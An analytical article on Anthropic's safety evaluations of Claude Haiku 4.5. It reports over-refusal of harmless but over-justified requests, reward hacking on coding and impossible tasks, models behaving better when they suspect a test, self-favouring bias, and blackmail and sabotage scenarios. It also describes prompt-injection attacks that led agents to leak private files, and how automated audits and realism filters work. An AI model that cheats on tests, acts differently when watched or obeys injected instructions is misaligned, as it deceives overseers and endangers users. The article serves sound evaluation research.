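Haiku 4.5 refused far more harmless requests on a harder test. In the Hub's February 2026 entry for Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes rewriting harmless requests to include elaborate justifications and academic framing. Haiku 4.5 refused 6.01% of them, compared with about 0.02% on the original test. Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50%, and Opus 4.6 only 0.04%. Anthropic called the test experimental, and its prompts are deliberately awkward, so 6% isn't an estimate for everyday use. But it suggests that Haiku 4.5 could mistake an over-explained request for a suspicious one, so a student who carefully justifies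 a question about toxins might be refused more often than one who just asks it.

Long conversations better test whether a model recognizes harmful intent, because a user can approach a forbidden subject gradually. Anthropic automatically generated conversations of up to 15 turns on subjects including biological weapons, romance scams and violent extremism. Haiku 4.5 failed 5% of the time or less in every category, while Haiku 3.5 failed up to 25% of the time in some. Haiku 4.5 was better at noticing when the conversation no longer matched the user's story. For example, when a user claimed to be a molecular biologist working on precision medicine and then drifted towards weapons, Haiku 3.5 more often continued to trust the claim. Anthropic acknowledges that these failure rates don't distinguish minor slips from dangerous answers.

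In 2026, Anthropic ran a different long-conversation test, in which a simulated user tried to get help with things like misleading voters. Anthropic reports that Haiku 4.5 responded appropriately throughout 93% of conversations on the API but only 87% on claude.ai, where Anthropic adds its standard system prompt. This is surprising because such prompts usually help. In the Opus 5 card, for instance, Anthropic found that claude.ai's safety instructions improved how that model handled harmful requests. Anthropic doesn't explain Haiku 4.5's lower score on claude.ai, but the result is another reason for developers to test a system prompt with the model they plan to use.

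### Prompt injection

All the tests so far cover misuse by the person making the request. In prompt injection, an attacker targets an innocent user by hiding instructions in an email, web page or file. An AI agent that reads the instructions may obey them, perhaps by sending the user's private data to the attacker.

The summary doesn't cover resistance to misuse, although the Hub's entry for Sonnet 4.5, from the month before, opens its safety highlights with that topic. Anthropic reports the results in the system card, as the share of attacks that each model or its safeguards prevented.

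| Setting | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 72.2% | 78.0% | 74.3% | Not supported |
| Computer use, with classifiers | 92.4% | 82.6% | 82.6% | Not supported |
| Connected services | 92.5% | 92.0% | 91.1% | 95.5% |
| Tool use | 93.4% | 96.0% | 90.6% | 91.6% |

In the computer-use test, the model performed tasks on a virtual machine by clicking and typing. The connected services were simulated email, Slack and shared documents, which the model reached through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking AI models to other systems. In the tool-use test, the model ran text commands. An attack succeeded if the model left its task to follow the hidden instructions.

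Haiku 4.5 was about as resistant as the larger models except in computer use, where more than a quarter of attacks worked. According to the Sonnet 4.5 card, the first and third settings had only 70 to 110 test cases each, while tool use had 500, so a gap of a point or two in the first and third settings means little.

Classifiers that screen for attacks raised Haiku 4.5's computer-use score by 20 points but Sonnet 4.5's by less than five. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. It may have improved the classifiers between the two releases, in which case Haiku 4.5's lead on that test comes from the newer classifiers and not from the model itself being more resistant to attacks. Anthropic left classifiers out of the other two tests because outside testing had shown they added little for Haiku 4.5.

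The card also includes a benchmark run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Haiku 4.5 had some of the best scores among the 25 model variants tested.

The results looked far worse a year later on a newer benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the British and American government institutes that test AI models. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that attackers succeeded against Haiku 4.5 within 15 attempts in 83.2% of cases, compared with 7.1% for Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% for Opus 5.5. These tests also left out Anthropic's additional safeguards.

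Much of the contrast with 2025 comes from the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 15 is 1 − (1 − p)^15. The connected-services test implies an attacker success rate of 7.5%, which would grow to 69% over 15 attempts. A rate of 83.2% over 15 attempts corresponds to about 11% per attempt. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and some scenarios are easier to attack than others. But it shows that a model can prevent more than 90% of individual attacks and still offer poor protection against someone who keeps trying.

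The attacks were different too. In the Hub's entry for Opus 5, Anthropic describes what appears to be the same benchmark, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks selected because they worked well across several models. The older internal tests used cases that Anthropic had built by hand or generated. The difference between the two years' scores therefore doesn't measure how much protection Haiku 4.5 lost, if any.

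Another test from October 2026 used an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained against earlier Claude models. Anthropic ran it 200 times on each of 54 scenarios. Against Haiku 4.5, 58% of attempts worked on coding tasks and 19% on computer use, reversing the pattern of 2025, when computer use was the model's weak point. Fewer than one in 1,000 worked against Haiku 5.5. Training the attacker against earlier models probably makes the newer model look somewhat better by comparison, but that is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

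There is little fully independent evidence. VentureBeat reported that the security firm PromptArmor used a prompt injection to extract private files through Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with folders on a user's computer. The attack worked against "Claude Haiku" (no version given) and also against Opus 4.5, so choosing the much larger model would not have protected the user.

Sunglasses, a security-tool vendor, reported a more favourable result in its 2026 test, *ANTHROPIC CVP — RUN 3*. Haiku 4.5 refused the malicious instructions embedded in the test material, completed the security analysis and behaved much like Opus 4.7. But this can't outweigh the Gray Swan results, because the test had only 13 prompts, all framed as defensive work, and Sunglasses itself warns against generalising from them.

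## How well did the model behave, and did it know it was being tested?

The summary's second safety highlight concerns whether the model lies to its users, flatters them or takes drastic action that nobody asked for, which a model can do even if it refuses malicious requests. Anthropic reports that Haiku 4.5 achieved its "strongest safety performance to date" in an automated behavioural audit, a test in which one AI model stages scenarios for another and a model grades the result. It also reports that Haiku 4.5 showed signs of knowing it was being tested in about 9% of the scenarios, which makes the good result harder to interpret.

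### How the audit works

Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as the auditor. It started from a short instruction describing a situation, then wrote the target model's system prompt, played the user, and invented tools and their results. If one approach failed, it could rewind the conversation and try another. Anthropic gives sample instructions in Sonnet 4.5's card. In one, a supposed programmer asks for chemistry advice and is gradually revealed to be running a methamphetamine operation. In another, the target model has already copied itself out of its developer's control and has notes on how to keep operating.

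A second Claude model checks the auditor's messages and can reject any that hint at a test. In Sonnet 4.5's audit, this realism filter reduced evaluation awareness (when a model recognises, whether or not it says so, that it may be in a test) by about 25% and raised misaligned behaviour by about 5%.

In the evaluation of Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 also graded 830 transcripts on 18 traits, including sycophancy, deceiving the user, self-preservation, cooperation with terrorism and sabotage of Anthropic. The main measure, "misaligned behaviour", combines many kinds of bad conduct, from helping a user do harm to doing harm unprompted.

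Anthropic warns in Haiku 4.5's card that the absolute scores mean little. Each score is an average over all the scenarios, but many kinds of misconduct are possible in only some of them. For example, a chat about a user's bad business idea gives the model no chance to help steal its own weights, but it still lowers the average for that trait. Comparisons between models on the same scenarios are more useful. In these comparisons, Haiku 4.5 did slightly better overall than Sonnet 4.5, with no large difference on any single trait, and far better than Haiku 3.5.

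Sonnet 4.5 was therefore grading a comparison that included itself. If it favoured its own transcripts, Haiku 4.5 would have looked worse by comparison, but if it missed faults that both models share, both would have looked better. A later check, done for the Opus 4.5 card, makes this less of a worry. Anthropic ran a version of Petri, its open-source auditing tool, with graders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Opus 4.5 led on the safety measures, and for the most part only Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 came close.

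### Signs that the model suspected a test

Sonnet 4.5's card includes some examples of evaluation awareness. In one, the auditor played a user who kept stating a strong opinion and then instantly reversing it. Sonnet 4.5 objected that people don't change their minds this way and added, "I think you're testing me". Many of its remarks similarly showed that it noticed someone was testing it, which an awkward user might also do, but didn't identify a formal safety evaluation.

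Haiku 4.5 made such remarks more often than Sonnet 4.5 and over three times as often as Opus 4.1. In an earlier version of the audit, without the realism filter and some related changes, the rate was over seven times Opus 4.1's. According to Anthropic, the remarks turned up in many different scenarios, mostly those that pushed the model hardest, and so probably affected most of the scores to a moderate degree. (Sonnet 4.5's card gives 13% for that model, but the audit there used a different auditor and grader, so the figure doesn't show that Haiku 4.5 was less suspicious.)

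The 9% figure includes only suspicions the model stated, so the true share could be higher. Anthropic did not reward or penalise the content of the model's written reasoning during reinforcement learning, which removes one reason for the model to leave its suspicions unstated. But the company says it has no reliable measure of how faithful that reasoning is.

The summary doesn't mention another test that the model's awareness of being tested largely ruined. Anthropic ran three families of extreme scenarios meant to tempt the model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for financial crimes. In all three, Haiku 4.5 often said it suspected a test. Each family consists of variations on one story, so Anthropic expected that the model had recognised the tests even when it didn't say so, and withheld the full results. Anthropic disclosed only that the model behaved almost perfectly,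 apart from a handful of cases in which it may have misunderstood the scenario.

Withholding the results was reasonable because good behaviour proves little if the model recognised the scenario as a test, although bad behaviour would have been a warning. Anthropic had been less strict two weeks earlier with Sonnet 4.5, which also often suspected a test. That model's card included results from a similar set of scenarios, with two deceptive actions in about 52,000 prompts.

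### Could the suspicion explain the good behaviour?

A model may behave better than usual when it identifies a situation as a test. If Haiku 4.5 did so during the audit, the results overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

Anthropic reserved its interpretability work, the study of a model's internal workings, for more capable models, so it did not examine Haiku 4.5 this way. Instead, it relied partly on what it had learned about Sonnet 4.5. Researchers had found patterns of activity inside Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent ideas such as testing or fiction. They suppressed these patterns one at a time and checked whether the model behaved worse.

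| Test of Sonnet 4.5 | Responses that mentioned a test | Harmful actions, normally | Harmful actions, with awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios with a tempting unethical option | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Sabotage of AI research, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the 100 tempting scenarios, suppressing random patterns caused no harmful actions, so the disruption alone doesn't explain the change. Even the worst result was below the older Sonnet 4's normal rate of about 11%, and on research sabotage Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on its awareness of being tested, but that the model had also really improved.

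Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that Haiku 4.5's awareness of being tested is hiding urgent problems. Its reasons are the encouraging results from the study of Sonnet 4.5, that model's good behaviour in use, and Haiku 4.5's more limited abilities.

Sonnet 4.5 had been on the market for only about two weeks, so its record of use was short, although Anthropic's staff had used early versions before that. Limited abilities make a hidden problem less dangerous but not less likely. The study of Sonnet 4.5 is the best evidence, but it concerns a different model, and it found that awareness of being tested improved behaviour somewhat. Together, the reasons make a severe hidden problem in Haiku 4.5 unlikely, but they aren't enough to show whether it behaves slightly better than Sonnet 4.5.

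Outside testers also examined Sonnet 4.5, though not Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic reprints their findings. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. But when the institute asked the models directly whether a situation was a test, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as earlier models. Older models may have recognised tests just as often without saying so. If so, their scores benefited too.

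But Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for deception, found that in at least some cases Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed it was highly aware of being tested. Apollo could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

A later test is less open to this objection because it used real conversations. Anthropic took 260 points in conversations where earlier Claude models had flattered users who seemed out of touch with reality, and had newer models write the next reply. Haiku 4.5 avoided flattery more often than Opus 4.5. Anthropic attributes this to training that encouraged Haiku 4.5 to push back, and admits that the model can sound harsh.

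### Three descriptions of one result

Anthropic described Haiku 4.5's audit result differently in the launch announcement, the summary and the card.

In the announcement, Anthropic claims that Haiku 4.5 has a "statistically significantly lower" rate of misaligned behaviour than Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1, "making Claude Haiku 4.5, by this metric, our safest model yet". The announcement doesn't mention evaluation awareness. In the summary, Anthropic claims the "strongest safety performance to date" on the audit's measures, then explains the awareness problem in the next paragraph and says that it reduces trust in the results "to an extent". In the card, Anthropic makes the same claim but adds that Haiku 4.5 is probably a slight improvement on Sonnet 4.5, and says it is "not confident" in such fine comparisons.

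Statistical significance doesn't resolve that doubt, because it shows only that a gap is unlikely to be random noise and can't correct for a bias in the test. Haiku 4.5 voiced more suspicion than Sonnet 4.5. As a rough guide to how much this could matter, reducing awareness by a quarter with the realism filter in Sonnet 4.5's audit increased misaligned behaviour by about 5%. If Haiku 4.5's lead was only a few percent, its greater awareness could account for all of it.

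In a larger audit in November 2025, Anthropic ran about 1,800 investigations per model and again found Haiku 4.5 better behaved than its other existing models, so the October ranking was probably not a fluke. However, the larger audit used the same general method and had the same weakness.

"Safest model yet" is the hardest claim to defend. The qualifier "by this metric" makes it technically correct but is easy to miss, and the audit doesn't measure every aspect of safety. For example, without added safeguards on either model, prompt injection during computer use worked more often on Haiku 4.5 than on Sonnet 4.5.

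The summary's phrase "strongest safety performance to date" accurately describes the scores, although Opus 4.5 beat them the next month. The evidence best supports Anthropic's more modest conclusion, stated in both the summary and the card, that Haiku 4.5 behaves better than "most of our earlier models".

### What Anthropic changed afterwards

Anthropic later concluded that parts of its training had accidentally encouraged recent models to reason about whether they were being tested, according to the Opus 4.5 card. It removed the parts it thought were responsible, and believes this is why Opus 4.5 voiced such suspicions less often than Haiku 4.5, "the model most prone to this to date". It did not train Opus 4.5 to keep quiet about tests, since that might only have hidden the problem.

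It also says that Opus 4.5, unlike Sonnet 4.5, was never trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail tests. Anthropic doesn't say whether Haiku 4.5 was. If it was, its nearly perfect behaviour in those tests would mean even less, because training would have prepared it for them.

The changes only partly worked. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, an early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested about half as often as Sonnet 4.5. But the model's awareness of being tested rose again during training, and the released version was about level with Sonnet 4.5 in Anthropic's audit. Anthropic suspects that teaching the model to think about why a user is asking something also taught it to consider testing as a possible reason.

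The Hub's entry for Opus 4.5 is misleading about this history. It says that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were both unusually aware of being tested, but that Anthropic could still assess them thoroughly enough, partly with methods based on interpretability. Anthropic used those methods on Sonnet 4.5 but not on Haiku 4.5.

### Cheating on coding tasks

The summary leaves out several other behavioural results from the card. The most important for programmers concern reward hacking, where a model meets the literal requirements of a task without doing what the user wanted. For example, it might write a program that passes the known tests but doesn't solve the problem.

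Anthropic measured this with coding problems on which earlier Claude models had often cheated, and with tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, where the model should give up and say so.

| Model | Cheating-prone tasks: cheating detected by a classifier | Cheating-prone tasks: failed hidden tests | Impossible tasks: minimal instructions | Impossible tasks: told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
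| Haiku 4.5 | 6% | 3% | 30% | 23% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 1% | 53% | 20% |
| Opus 4.1 | 14% | 7% | 80% | 45% |
| Haiku 3.5 | 60% | 38% | 33% | 5% |

Anthropic says that Haiku 4.5 cheated about as much as Sonnet 4.5 on average and about half as much as Haiku 3.5. These averages are fair, but they don't show how little Haiku 4.5 responded to instructions. Telling it not to cheat on impossible tasks reduced its cheating rate by only seven percentage points, compared with 33 for Sonnet 4.5 and 28 for Haiku 3.5. When told not to cheat, Haiku 3.5 cheated far less than Haiku 4.5. Anthropic chose tasks likely to elicit cheating, so the rates don't apply to everyday work, but developers can't count on an instruction in the prompt to prevent cheating.

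### Bias

To test for political bias, Anthropic asked the models for arguments on both sides of an issue and compared the answers' length, tone, hedging and willingness to engage. In standard mode, Haiku 4.5's answers were substantially uneven 5.3% of the time, the same rate as Sonnet 4.5, compared with 38.7% for Haiku 3.5. Across standard mode and extended thinking, the rate was 10% for Haiku 4.5 and 3.3% for Sonnet 4.5. If the two modes counted equally, Haiku 4.5's rate with extended thinking was nearly 15%.

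The unevenness was mostly in style and went in both directions. Haiku 4.5 gave both sides each time, but it argued more fully for abolishing mandatory minimum prison sentences than for keeping them, and it wrote the case against gun regulation in flowing prose and the case for it in bullet points.

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes. When the text didn't contain enough information to answer, Haiku 4.5 was right 98.0% of the time, up from 88.8% for Haiku 3.5. But when the text did contain the answer, it was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for Haiku 3.5 and 82.2% for Sonnet 4.5. Its bias scores were close to zero, so the errors didn't lean strongly towards stereotypes. Haiku 4.5 may have become reluctant to draw conclusions about people even when the text justified them.

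Haiku 4.5 also showed a slight bias towards itself. In one audit, it was given a table of made-up scores with anonymous model names and picked the best performer, "Model B". When "Model A" was given a Claude name, it picked that model instead and gave a different reason. It often warned that it might be biased, and it didn't favour itself when the gap in performance was large. Hiding model names would still be sensible when using it to compare AI models.

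In a separate test of its ability to carry out a harmful task secretly, Haiku 4.5 succeeded only occasionally, and Anthropic judged the risk of subtle sabotage to be very low.

### Model welfare

Anthropic is uncertain whether AI systems have interests of their own, but it also looked for behaviour that might matter if they do. It ran only a partial assessment because Haiku 4.5 was not a frontier model. In the audit transcripts, Haiku 4.5, like Sonnet 4.5, expressed less emotion and was less positive than earlier Claude models. Anthropic thinks this came partly from its efforts to reduce sycophancy.

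The company also had the model choose between doing a task and opting out. Haiku 4.5 strongly avoided harmful tasks but was more willing than earlier models to take on harmless ones. Sonnet 4.5 had preferred only 70.2% of harmless tasks to opting out. Anthropic found Haiku 4.5's sharp increase mildly encouraging but surprising, and said it was treating the result with caution. Opus 4.5 later showed a similar willingness, choosing over 97% of harmless tasks.
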